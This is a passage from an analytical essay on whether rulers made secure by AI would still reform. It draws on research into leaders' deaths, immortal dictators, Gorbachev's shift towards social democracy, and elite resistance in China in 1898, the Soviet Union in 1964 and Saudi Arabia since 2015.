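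Le Duan's death still mattered because it gave Truong Chinh control of the report, but it was not the only cause of reform. The party had allowed partial contracts in farming since 1981, inflation passed 700% in 1986, and Vietnam's Soviet patrons were losing patience with the cost of supporting it. Truong Chinh changed only the party's methods, and the party kept its monopoly on power, as he intended. A ruler made secure by AI could make a similar tour and reach a similar conclusion, provided officials still reported bad news and the ruler still cared whether people were poor.

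### What usually happens when an autocrat dies

China and Vietnam are only two cases, and both are famous because reform followed a leader's death. Economists and political scientists have studied much larger sets of leaders' deaths from natural causes, which are useful because nobody chooses their timing. If policy changes more than usual after such deaths, the leader was probably affecting policy.

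In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) did this for economic growth. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries had usable data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth varies from year to year, so the test is whether it changed more after a leader's death than it normally does in that country. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between two averages of T years has a variance of 2σ²/T by chance alone. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by that figure and took the average, J, which should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 overall and 1.62 for autocrats. If each leader's quality is unrelated to that of the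 one before, a leader who is one standard deviation better raises yearly growth by σ√((J − 1)/T). With σ at about 6 percentage points and T at 5, this is 1.5 points a year overall and 2.1 points for autocrats. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

*National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008) puts China's growth at 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. But Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had strong effects on growth only in autocracies without political parties, and none in autocracies with them, so China is an exception to the average for regimes of its kind. Across all 57 deaths they studied, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. A leader's death changes policy, but the next ruler is as likely to be worse as better. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) finds that few individual leaders have a statistically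 significant effect, so even where leaders matter in general, it is hard to know which ones did.

In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) studied democracy instead. He used data on non-democracies from 1875 to 2004 and rated their institutions on a scale from 0 (pure autocracy) to 1 (pure democracy). Richer autocracies tended to become more democratic, but mostly after the ruler had left. In the decade after a dictator's natural death, a country with an income of $10,000 a head gained 0.19 more on the scale than one with $1,000. In decades when no leader left, income made no difference. Of the 21 dictators under whom income passed $6,000, 16 were followed by liberalisation within ten years.

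China was far poorer than that in 1976, so on Treisman's account it is no surprise that it didn't democratise after Mao. Writing early in Xi Jinping's rule, Treisman thought China had only recently reached the income range where continued autocracy needs explaining.

Treisman explains the pattern mostly by selection. Rulers inclined to reform either democratise or lose power quickly, so those who last never wanted to reform. Rulers who went on to serve 17 years were unresponsive to rising income even in their first year. The share with college degrees falls from 58% among rulers in their first year to 36% among those in their thirtieth. He finds weaker evidence that individual rulers also reform less the longer they stay in power.

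Long-serving dictators are a somewhat misleading guide to rulers protected by AI because the two groups would be selected differently. Some reformers in his data lost office because reform exposed them to rivals. AI protection would have kept them in power, so secure rulers as a group might include more reformers than today's long-serving dictators do. But secure rulers who want to hand over power would still leave the group, so those who remain would be the ones who want to keep it.

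Regimes usually outlive their rulers. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares these deaths with other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
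| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of exit | 6% | 32% |

When a leader's death brought down the regime, a new autocracy followed in 70% of cases, so about three of the 79 deaths were followed by a new democracy. Strong institutions helped regimes survive. When the leader died, 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of dictatorships backed by a strong party or army.

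The comparison partly reflects that coups and revolts happen to regimes already in trouble. Still, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's explanation is convincing. The people around a dying dictator chose to support him, and they keep their privileges if they agree quickly on a successor. That successor inherits the dictator's power over policy but has no particular reason to use it in the same way. In 1976 the Chinese elite shared control over who ruled, and they defended it by arresting four colleagues in a single night. Farming and trade policy had depended heavily on Mao's word, so it became easier to change after he died.

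Later work by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz fits this. *After Putin* (2022) found that after 1992 democracy followed the exit of only 24% of autocrats who had ruled for twenty years or more, compared with 48% of those who had ruled for less. But repression tended to ease in the five years after an autocrat left, most of all after long personal rule. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suspect this is partly a return to normal, since such rulers become more repressive towards the end.

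Assassinations seem to lead to democracy more often. Jones reports a comparison of assassinated autocrats with autocrats who survived an attempt, in which the deaths led to democracy at three times the background rate. Three times a low rate can still be low, so the two findings need not conflict.

### If rulers stopped dying

Caplan's ranking of succession as the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China is part of a larger argument about permanent dictatorship. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published from the chapter that became Caplan (2008), *The totalitarian threat*, he points out that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death and that China began moving towards markets after Mao's. He concludes that a totalitarian regime must solve succession to last. While freer countries exist, it must also let future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and leaders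 who learn about them may lose their faith. He therefore regards any technology that solves the succession problem as a great danger.

The evidence supports Caplan on the size of the changes but not on their direction. Khrushchev relaxed the terror after succeeding Stalin, but Brezhnev tightened controls again after succeeding Khrushchev. Truong Chinh's conversion also shows that a succession may merely promote someone who has already changed his mind.

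Sandberg is less worried than Caplan about immortal dictators. *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with him, cites Caplan's estimate of an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia and notes that Sandberg disagrees. Sandberg estimates that not aging would add four years to a dictator's average rule of about 12. He uses a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how age changes a leader's yearly risk of losing power. The risk is high at first, falls as the ruler removes rivals, and then slowly climbs. He says the gain is small because most dictators fall to the dangerous people around them.

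The rulers who matter most here are long-ruling personal dictators such as Stalin and Mao, and an overall average obscures how often they die in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death in office was the most common exit for personal dictators who had lasted twenty years, accounting for 40% of exits, and 50% among those aged 65 or over.

Sandberg's estimate also assumes that rivals remain a threat, and a rough calculation shows how much the result depends on this. Suppose a ruler faces a constant yearly risk r of removal by other people and d of death or incapacity from age, so that expected rule is 1/(r + d) years. Sandberg's figures of 12 years with ageing and 16 without it imply that r is about 6% and d about 2%. If AI protection cut r to 0.1% and rulers still aged, expected rule would rise to about 46 years, and less in practice, because the risk of death climbs steeply in old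 age. If ageing ended too, it would be 1,000 years. Ending ageing would therefore add more than 900 years under AI protection, compared with four years at the risk of removal implied by Sandberg's figures.

A ruler's death might not free his successors to change course if officials kept consulting the kind of AI record of a founder's views that Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought describe. The Two Whatevers were a much weaker human version of this. Mao left behind speeches and slogans, and his heirs could pick the convenient ones. The campaign to judge policies by practice, for example, cited his advice to seek truth from facts. A faithful AI model of Mao would have rejected household farming again, as Mao did in 1962. With such a model in place, Hua could not have quietly moved on from Mao's policies while swearing loyalty to them, and Deng could not have condemned the Cultural Revolution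 in Mao's name.

Sandberg proposes term limits to restore succession by law when rulers and professors no longer age. China tried this in its 1982 constitution, which limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the top posts in the party and the army, which carry real power, had no such limit. Deng ruled without ever holding the presidency. But Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both left the office after two terms, and the rule became part of a wider expectation that leaders would step down.

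In March 2018 the national legislature removed the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping, the son of the Guangdong secretary who had asked for the economic zones, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. Such attempts often fail elsewhere. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie which found that, of the leaders who reached their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018, about a third tried to get round the limit and about half of those failed. Courts, parties or crowds stopped them, and a ruler with loyal AI forces could ignore all three. But AI officials could also enforce a term limit more strictly than any court, if a ruler ordered them to and gave up the power to cancel the order.

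## Gorbachev: a ruler whose goals changed in office

Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, and so the ruler of the Soviet Union, on 11 March 1985. He was 54, and the three leaders before him had died within the previous two and a half years. He set out to make the communist system work better. By the spring of 1990 he had introduced contested elections, let the countries of Eastern Europe abandon communism, and persuaded his party to give up its legal monopoly on power. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and he lost his job.

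Deng changed China's policies to keep the party in power, but Gorbachev's goals themselves seem to have changed while he was in office. The Oxford political scientist Archie Brown has made the fullest case for this. In *Did Gorbachev as General Secretary Become a Social Democrat?* (Brown, 2013), he concludes that Gorbachev began as a Communist reformer and became a social democrat, roughly someone who wants a fair, regulated market economy under a government that voters can dismiss. If Brown is right, a sitting ruler's goals can change a great deal in about five years.

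### From a faster economy to contested elections

Gorbachev's first programme was conventional. In April 1985 he told the party's Central Committee that new technology, better management and tighter discipline could speed up the economy. Extracts from the speech open *V Politbyuro TsK KPSS* (Chernyaev, Medvedev and Shakhnazarov, 2007), a collection of notes that three of his close colleagues took at meetings of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country. Gorbachev called the effort perestroika ("restructuring") and paired it with glasnost ("openness"). In *Perestroika and New Thinking* (2021), he admits that political reform was not an aim at first and that he expected the party to carry out the changes.

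In January 1987 the Central Committee accepted that the party's own leaders were to blame for the country's stagnation, and political reform came onto the agenda. That autumn Gorbachev drafted a speech for the seventieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and the Politburo reviewed it on 15 October. The draft spoke of "socialist pluralism" and called what the Soviet Union had built an "authoritarian-bureaucratic model of socialism".

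*Gorbachev and Perestroika* (Brown, 2010) quotes the official transcript, in which Heydar Aliev called pluralism an alien concept. Anatoly Lukyanov would accept only a pluralism of opinion, because the party would not share power with anyone. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, objected that the "authoritarian-bureaucratic model" was a Western formula. As a partial concession, Gorbachev offered to replace "model" with "methods" or "means".

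The meeting is friendlier in the colleagues' notes, *V Politbyuro TsK KPSS*. Aliev accepts the substance of pluralism and only wants a Russian word for it, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, tells the others not to be afraid of it. In both records Gorbachev is more open to reform than most of those present, but at this point he was still defending democracy as a means to socialism. He told the meeting that a lack of democracy explained the disasters of Soviet history, and that socialism could not develop its potential without democracy.

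Resistance hardened in March 1988, when a Moscow newspaper published a long defence of Stalinist principles by a chemistry teacher, Nina Andreeva. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, promoted the article. *Mikhail Gorbachev* (Brown, 2021) describes how Gorbachev responded by making his programme more radical. On 27 May the party published its "theses" for that summer's special Nineteenth Party Conference. The English text, in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Preparation for the 19th Party Conference* (1988), welcomes a "real pluralism of opinions" and defends free discussion of the past. But it takes the one-party system for granted and says that debate is fruitful only if it serves socialism. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, thought the theses were closer to European social democracy than to earlier Soviet documents. The theses did move in that direction,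 but European social democrats rejected one-party rule.

According to Chernyaev, in *Document No. 26*, Gorbachev told the Politburo on 20 June that he wanted Communists to win their seats on the soviets, or councils, in free votes, so that they "would be in power legally for the first time". He also wanted the General Secretary to be bound by law, but he postponed the question of other parties. The editors of the English version infer that he expected free voting to keep the party in its leading role. The conference opened eight days later, and he coaxed its delegates into approving contested elections for a legislature with real power.

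In the elections of spring 1989, voters chose two-thirds of the deputies directly, and public organisations, including the party, chose the rest. By Gorbachev's count, 85% of the new deputies were party members, but 35 senior officials lost. Most of the Politburo saw this as a defeat, but he told them it was a major step forward. He could now see that free voting could remove party officials, and he continued the reforms. In February 1990 he won the Central Committee's support for giving up the party's guaranteed "leading role", and in March the new legislature removed it from the constitution.

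Gorbachev was more careful with his own post than with the party's power. He entered the legislature through one of the party's reserved seats, and in March 1990 he had the legislature, not the voters, elect him president. The exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev thinks he was afraid of losing a general election (*Russia's redundant revolutionary*, a review of Gorbachev's memoirs, Times Higher Education, 1996). So there is better evidence that Gorbachev stopped putting the party's power first than that he stopped caring about his own.

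His idea of socialism had also changed. In October 1990 he told Felipe González, Spain's Socialist prime minister, that socialism meant a movement towards freedom, democracy and a better life for the people. In 1987 he had valued democracy because it would help socialism, but by 1990 he was using "socialism" to mean democracy with decent living conditions. The party's main programme documents of 1990 and 1991, which he largely shaped, were also social democratic, although Brown notes that many party officials had no intention of acting on them.

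Gorbachev spoke similarly in private, although his remark to a Spanish socialist might have been politeness. On 5 December 1990 he told his aide Georgy Shakhnazarov that nobody would push him into dictatorship and that he would sooner resign. He had used force that January, when he sent troops into Baku, partly to stop nationalists from taking over Azerbaijan, and they killed more than a hundred people. But he did not use force to try to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

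### What changed his mind

In the 1970s, long before he took power, Gorbachev made several short trips to Western Europe and came home asking himself why people lived worse in the Soviet Union. He also began to doubt that socialist democracy was better than the "bourgeois" kind. In 1983 and 1984 he visited Canada, Italy and Britain and met their leading politicians.

His advisers knew the West too. Alexander Yakovlev returned in 1983 from ten years as ambassador to Canada more critical of the Soviet system than when he left. Gorbachev recruited Anatoly Chernyaev, his main adviser on foreign policy, from the Central Committee's International Department, whose staff knew more than most officials about the outside world. He also drew on the Moscow research institutes that studied foreign politics and economies, where many researchers had doubted the official line for years. Brown argues that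 even a radical General Secretary could not have changed the system without such people inside the party. They had to argue carefully. In *Text of Presentation at the CC CPSU Politburo Session* (Yakovlev, 1987), Yakovlev insisted that only democratic methods could resolve the tensions of perestroika, but assured his colleagues that democracy meant discipline and the rule of law.

Zdenek Mlynar, a Czech, studied law with Gorbachev in Moscow from 1950 to 1955. In 1967 he spent two days with the Gorbachevs in the southern city of Stavropol and told them about the reforms he hoped for. The next year he became a leader of the Prague Spring, an attempt at a freer communism that ended when Soviet tanks arrived. It is hard to know how much Mlynar influenced Gorbachev, because Gorbachev, then a regional official, went along with the invasion. In 1979 Mlynar described his friend to Brown as "open-minded,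 intelligent, and anti-Stalinist". Brown thinks open-mindedness was the most important of these qualities.

Opposition also changed Gorbachev. He recalls that by 1986 party and state officials were obstructing his policies. In 1987 he concluded that reform would fail unless ordinary citizens took part and the party gave up direct control of the state. Brown agrees that resistance to even moderate reform did much to make Gorbachev more radical, as did the new arguments that glasnost allowed people to make. Gorbachev first adopted elections as a new means of reform that would get around the officials, and his goals seem to have changed afterwards.

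A ruler with AI officials could still travel and listen to advisers, but would not meet the resistance that Gorbachev met from his officials. If they had carried out the programme of 1985 as ordered, he would have had no reason to appeal to voters over their heads. He might have discovered sooner that the programme was inadequate, because he could not have blamed anyone for obstructing it. But that discovery would have given him more reason to introduce markets than to hold elections.

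### Was he forced to reform?

Brown argues that the Soviet Union had a choice about whether to reform, and he calls the common belief that it didn't a myth. He describes the economy as stagnant but not in crisis. Official figures put growth at 2.7% in 1984, though the CIA thought it was nearer zero. The open dissident movement was weaker in 1985 than it had been ten or twenty years earlier. North Korea's economy has done far worse than the Soviet one, and its rulers have kept control for decades.

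Brown is just as sceptical that military pressure caused the reforms. The United States had a much larger lead in the 1950s and 1960s, and Soviet leaders responded by arming faster, reaching rough parity by the early 1970s. President Reagan himself estimated that his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, might be decades away. Politburo transcripts from 1983 and 1984 show that his toughest policies strengthened the hardliners in Moscow. The other Politburo members faced the same economy and the same rival as Gorbachev, but Brown is sure from their memoirs, interviews and recorded remarks that none of them would have chosen democratisation.

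Gorbachev said something similar in private. On 28 September 1987, according to Chernyaev and colleagues, he told the Politburo that they could have held on as they were, adjusting to events while the country drifted. This is better evidence than a memoir, although he was praising his colleagues' courage at the time, which gave him some reason to present reform as a free choice.

The case for pressure is still serious. Gorbachev writes that in some years military spending took 25–30% of national output, five or six times the share in the United States. The party's 1988 theses say that the years of stagnation had brought the country to the brink of economic crisis. Conditions got worse after he took office. The price of oil fell to 12 dollars a barrel, which by his account wiped out two-thirds of the revenue from oil exports. On 8 October 1987 the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the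 Politburo that foreign currency earnings from exports had fallen from 25 billion to 17 billion in two years. The budget deficit was 84 billion roubles, and in 1988 the government would have to spend two-thirds of its foreign currency on its debts. Zhores Medvedev thinks Gorbachev became a convinced reformer only at the end of 1986. By then the oil price had collapsed, the Chernobyl nuclear accident had added large costs, and an anti-alcohol campaign was cutting tax revenue from vodka. Brown's picture of 1985 does not fully answer this, because Gorbachev made his most radical decisions later.

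But a shortage of money is a reason to cut military spending, raise prices and open markets. Gorbachev did cut the armed forces, but he put off price reform, perhaps the most urgent remedy for the shortages, and pressed ahead with elections, which made unpopular measures harder to impose. Even Zhores Medvedev says that Gorbachev could have combined economic reform with repression, as China did. Repression was risky. Nicolae Ceauşescu tried it in Romania in December 1989, and his opponents shot him. But Deng had shown in June of that year that it could work.

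Pressure therefore explains why Gorbachev wanted reform, and probably some of his haste, but not why he chose contested elections. His case gives only partial reason to hope that secure rulers would reform, because Brown counts economic stagnation and the cost of the arms race among the things that first pushed Gorbachev to act. A ruler with a booming economy and no rivals might never begin to reform.

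### What he did not foresee

The historian Mark Kramer writes in *Mikhail Gorbachev and the Origins of Perestroika* (2021) that Gorbachev took office determined to strengthen the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with Eastern Europe, but presided over the collapse of both. Zhores Medvedev adds that the reforms lacked a consistent direction because they had no general strategy. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment describes Gorbachev's mixture of Lenin, democracy and a market economy as a contradiction that could never have worked. On this view, he tried to modernise the Soviet Union and lost control of the process.

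Brown agrees that Gorbachev never meant to break up the country, but thinks it is superficial to judge him by what he intended in 1985, since his intentions changed. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gorbachev gave up some things deliberately and lost others by mistake. He chose to give up the party's monopoly on power. He also let Eastern Europe go, even though his ally Vadim Medvedev had warned him early in 1989 that his talk of free choice would lead to a crisis there. Gorbachev answered that those countries would have to decide for themselves how to live. He tried to keep the Soviet Union together by negotiating a new treaty among its republics, but he miscalculated, and he has admitted that he and his colleagues did not see at first how serious the national grievances were. Treisman has found that incumbents' mistakes contributed to most transitions to democracy.

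Whether Gorbachev would have gone ahead if he had known how it would end probably depends on when he found out. In 1985 he believed that the system was worth saving, and a reliable account of 1991 would very likely have made him stop or look for a safer route. He came to think that 1987 and 1988 had been the right time for radical economic reform, and that missing it was a strategic error. By December 1990 several republics were already trying to leave, and he still told Shakhnazarov that he would resign rather than become a dictator. At the age of 90, he wrote that he would have done many things differently but that perestroika was right, though a man defending his life's work could be expected to write this.

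If so, the change in his goals depended on his not foreseeing where his reforms would lead. Each step was acceptable by the values he held when he took it, and some steps exposed him to people and events that changed those values. A ruler with very accurate forecasts could foresee the last step and judge it by the values he held before taking the first. If an AI adviser had told Gorbachev in 1985 that glasnost would help end party rule within six years, he might have cancelled it, even though, with his changed values, he defended it in 1990.

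Forecasts could also encourage some reforms. A ruler who wants to allow free speech but fears civil war could use them to find the safest order of reforms, and loyal AI forces could prevent a coup in the meantime. These protections would do less to encourage a ruler to hold an election he expected to lose. Political upheavals may remain hard to predict even for very capable AI, in which case some rulers will still begin reforms that lead to changes they would have refused at the start.

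### How the Politburo came to choose him

The Politburo was not looking for a reformer when it picked Gorbachev. Brown finds that Gorbachev was the only reformer by disposition among its voting members in March 1985. Yuri Andropov, who led the party from 1982 to 1984, had valued Gorbachev's energy and ability and greatly widened his responsibilities. This made Gorbachev the natural deputy to the next leader, Konstantin Chernenko. On the evening Chernenko died, Gorbachev called and chaired a Politburo meeting, which put him in charge of the funeral. By then, that role usually indicated who would be the next leader. The formal vote the next day was unanimous. Aliev said in 1990 that none of the Politburo's members had known Gorbachev would be a reformer.

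They had some clues. In December 1984 Gorbachev gave a speech on ideology that contained some of his new thinking. The speech was printed, but the men who were about to give him supreme power paid less attention to it than Brown, a foreign academic, who discussed it at length in an article published a few months later. An AI system that had read everything Gorbachev wrote and monitored his private conversations would have noticed both the speech and his Czech friend.

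Even a perfect lie detector could not have revealed all of Gorbachev's later views in 1985, because he did not yet know what he would believe in 1988. To keep him out, the Politburo would have had to predict how he would respond to new experiences, or reject anyone so open-minded. Brown is certain that Gorbachev's colleagues would not have chosen him if he had already held his later views and they had known it.

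The Soviet leadership accepted some of this risk because it needed an able, healthy man to revive a sluggish economy. A regime whose AI officials did most of the work could settle for a dull loyalist. So AI would probably make it rarer for regimes to promote reformers without knowing it, as the Soviet one did. Chance also played a part. Brown points out that if Gorbachev had died in December 1984 instead of the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, the next 25 years would have gone very differently.

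### The coup of August 1991

Soviet officials could still remove a leader, as they had removed Khrushchev in 1964. On 18 August 1991, two days before several republics were due to sign the new Union Treaty, a group of them put Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. The plotters included his vice-president, his prime minister, the defence minister and the chairman of the KGB. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic in June, led the resistance in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had wanted to save the Soviet Union, but the coup hastened its end. The treaty never took effect, most of the remaining republics declared independence, and power passed to Yeltsin. Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December.

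Forces that obeyed only Gorbachev would have made the coup impossible, and AI officials would have removed the bureaucracy's resistance to economic reform. Brown points out that Gorbachev could transform foreign policy after replacing a handful of people, which he did within a year. Economic reform, however, depended on scores of ministries, on factory managers across the country and on regional party secretaries, many of whom had a stake in the old system. With obedient AI officials, Gorbachev could have achieved much more in 1990. But he would also have had them in 1985, when he would have used them to make the old system work.

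## Elites who block a ruler's reforms: China in 1898, Khrushchev in 1964, Saudi Arabia since 2015

The plotters of August 1991 moved too late to save the system that Gorbachev was dismantling. Insiders in China in 1898 and the Soviet Union in 1964 acted in time, removing a reforming ruler and cancelling most of his changes. In Saudi Arabia since 2015, a prince has weakened the insiders first and then reformed without them. His position is closer to that of a ruler with AI enforcement.

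### Why rulers need supporters

No ruler can collect taxes, guard the palace and arrest opponents alone. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out the selectorate theory, in which leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose help they need. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smaller group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

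A ruler can reward supporters with private goods such as cash, or with public goods such as hospitals, which benefit everyone. If a ruler divides $1 billion among 1,000 supporters, each gets $1 million. If there are a million supporters, each gets only $1,000 and would probably prefer the hospitals. Small coalitions of supporters therefore tend to lead to corruption and large ones to public services, whatever the ruler's character.

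In the theory, how much a ruler must pay supporters to stay loyal depends on W/S, a supporter's chance of a place in the next leader's coalition. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from a million people, that chance is one in a thousand, and few supporters will risk backing a challenger. If only 2,000 people qualify, the chance is one in two, and the ruler has to pay supporters well.

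AI enforcement would push W towards zero. The ruler would no longer need to buy anyone's support, and the theory would do little to predict how he spent the money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors often illustrate the danger with King Leopold II. During his reign, Belgium greatly widened the suffrage and limited child labour, and its governments needed the support of a growing electorate. In the Congo, which he held as personal property from 1885 to 1908, he needed the support of only his officers and agents, and his forced-labour regime may have killed millions. The comparison is imperfect, because elected ministers made most Belgian policy and racism shaped his treatment of the Congolese.

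Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. A ruler secure against both groups would have neither of these reasons to change institutions.

Historically, insiders have been a much greater danger to authoritarian leaders than the public has. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts 303 such leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by known means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These 303 leaders are about two-thirds of all those in the data, so insiders removed a little under half of the total.

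Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to replace them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Becoming established is difficult because each attempt to take more power may provoke the allies to rebel. The few who succeed usually lose power in some other way. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. AI enforcement could let ordinary dictators become established without risking a rebellion by their allies.

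### The Hundred Days of 1898

The Guangxu Emperor of China came to the throne at the age of three, and his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, ruled for him. Many officials still treated her as the real ruler after he came of age, according to The China Project's *When China's reformers believed anything was possible*. In 1895 China lost a war to Japan, a country it had expected to beat easily.

From 11 June 1898, the Guangxu emperor issued reform edicts for 103 days. They created a university in Beijing, changed the civil service examinations, and promoted railways, banks, scientific farming and Western military training. His aim, as stated in the first day's edicts, was to put China "on a level with the best of the Western powers". Like Japan's leaders thirty years earlier, he was responding to foreign pressure by changing means rather than ends.

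The Guangxu emperor had some real power. In *Communications to the Editor*, a reply to the historian Young-tsu Wong, Kwong points out that the emperor could still appoint and dismiss officials. He dismissed his old tutor, Weng Tonghe, removed all six heads of the Board of Ceremony at once, and made four reformers junior secretaries in the Grand Council, his main advisory body. The programme also seems to have been largely his own. Its most famous advocate, the scholar Kang Youwei, claimed to have had an audience of two and a half hours, but a man who saw the emperor the same day remembered Kang coming out after little more than ten minutes. Guangxu never summoned Kang again.

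But the emperor left the old decision-making process in place. He usually sent proposals to officials for review before deciding, met the senior grand councillors every day, and had the four new secretaries submit their views through the councillors. Most provincial governors ignored the edicts and waited to see who would win at court. Ronglu, an ally of Cixi, commanded the troops around the capital.

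On 21 September Cixi took back control. She had six reformers executed and confined the emperor, her nephew, to an island in the palace grounds until he died in 1908. The university survived, but she reversed most of the other measures. Wong accepts the familiar account, in which the reformers asked a general, Yuan Shikai, to move against Cixi and he told Ronglu. Kwong thinks the evidence for the plot is inconclusive and doubts that Yuan's disclosure set off the coup. In either version, the emperor could not stop the governors from blocking his reforms by delay or Cixi from blocking them by force.

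Cixi's veto had protected her own position, but she was willing to reform when a greater threat appeared. After foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, she adopted much of her nephew's programme, including the abolition of the old examinations in 1905, but the dynasty fell only a few years later.

If AI officials had obeyed the emperor, his edicts would have taken effect in every province. But Cixi had ruled for decades before he did, and she would probably have built the system and kept the final say over it. She would then have used it to stop him in June, when his reforms began. Automation leaves a veto only with the people who control the machines, so reform depends on whether the reformer controls them.

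### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

Nikita Khrushchev survived one attempt to remove him. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted against him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could dismiss him. Military aircraft flew its members to Moscow, and they kept him in office. Many of them were regional party secretaries, and he had just increased their power by replacing most of the central economic ministries with about a hundred regional councils.

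Khrushchev then threatened the positions of the officials who had saved him. New party rules in 1961 required at least a quarter of the Central Committee's members, and a third of those on regional committees, to be replaced at each regular election. In November 1962 he split most regional and local party committees in two, one for industry and one for agriculture, so a secretary who had run a whole province now shared it with a rival. He hoped that specialists would raise output, especially of food, but the harvest of 1963 was so poor that the government had to buy grain abroad.

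During 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues quietly sounded out the Central Committee about removing Khrushchev. The head of the KGB joined them, so Khrushchev's guards answered to the plotters. On 12 October the Presidium called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea. When he arrived the next day, they accused him of rash reorganisations, rudeness and one-man rule. On 14 October the Central Committee accepted his "request" to retire. This time he had nobody to appeal to, because the regional secretaries who had rescued him in 1957 were among those he had demoted.

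Khrushchev's successors reunited the party committees within five weeks, restored the central ministries in 1965 and abolished the turnover quotas in 1966. On the evening his colleagues moved to oust him, according to later accounts, Khrushchev said that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire, and that ending such fear was his own contribution. The remark fits Svolik's distinction. Khrushchev had made the leadership contested again by ending mass terror against officials, and he lost his job as a result.

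It is less clear that the insiders blocked anything valuable. The quotas might have opened up the party's ranks, but splitting the committees caused much confusion. Khrushchev had also brought the world close to nuclear war in 1962 by sending missiles to Cuba, so the insiders who ended his reforms also removed an erratic man from control of nuclear weapons. None of his reorganisations threatened the party's monopoly, so with loyal AI officials he could have gone on reorganising the Soviet state for as long as he lived without it ceasing to be a one-party state.

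### Saudi Arabia: reform after the insiders lost their power

Less than three weeks after Khrushchev's fall, senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud, and leading clerics issued a ruling to justify it. Saudi kings shared power with both groups for the next half-century. Different branches of the royal family controlled the army, the interior ministry and the National Guard, so no king could be sure of winning a fight. When militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, the king sought the clergy's approval before sending in troops, and the clergy gained stricter control of social life in the following years. King Abdullah, who reigned from 2005 to 2015, opened a university where men and women studied together and sent many thousands of students abroad, but he never lifted the ban on women driving.

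Salman succeeded King Abdullah in January 2015 and made his son Mohammed, then 29, defence minister. Mohammed bin Salman soon became the country's effective ruler.

| Year | Rivals weakened | Social rules relaxed | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Religious police lose the power of arrest | First steps towards public concerts | 47 executions in one day |
| 2017 | Mohammed bin Nayef loses the succession and the interior ministry; Prince Miteb loses the National Guard; hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen detained | Decree allows women to drive | Arrests of clerics and other critics |
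| 2018 | | Cinemas reopen; women begin to drive | Arrests of women's rights campaigners; agents kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul |
| 2019–20 | Arrests of Mohammed bin Nayef and the king's brother Ahmed | Women over 21 can travel without a guardian's permission | Further arrests of writers and activists |
| 2022 | Mohammed bin Salman becomes prime minister | | 81 executions in one day; a 34-year sentence for posts on Twitter, later reduced |
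| 2024–25 | | | At least 345 executions in 2024 and more than 350 in 2025, both records |

By the end of 2017 Mohammed bin Salman controlled all three of Saudi Arabia's armed forces. The decree allowing women to drive came three months after he displaced Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince, and within weeks of the arrests of clerics. The country's senior clerical council, which had long supported the driving ban, endorsed its removal. Women's lives have changed substantially, and the share of Saudi women in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2017, to about 35%.

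The motives were mostly economic. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and the crown prince's development plan, Vision 2030, needed working women, tourists and foreign investors. He may also simply dislike the clergy's rules. The two motives are hard to separate because he has not had to choose between them.

When Mohammed bin Salman has had to choose between reform and his own control, he has chosen control. A few weeks before the ban on women driving ended, the police arrested women who had campaigned against it, which suggests that he wanted the reform to be seen as his decision rather than something the campaigners had won. American intelligence agencies concluded that he approved the operation against the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, though he denies ordering it. In 2026 the kingdom still has no elected national parliament and no legal parties,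 although a law that took effect in January lets foreigners buy property in designated areas.

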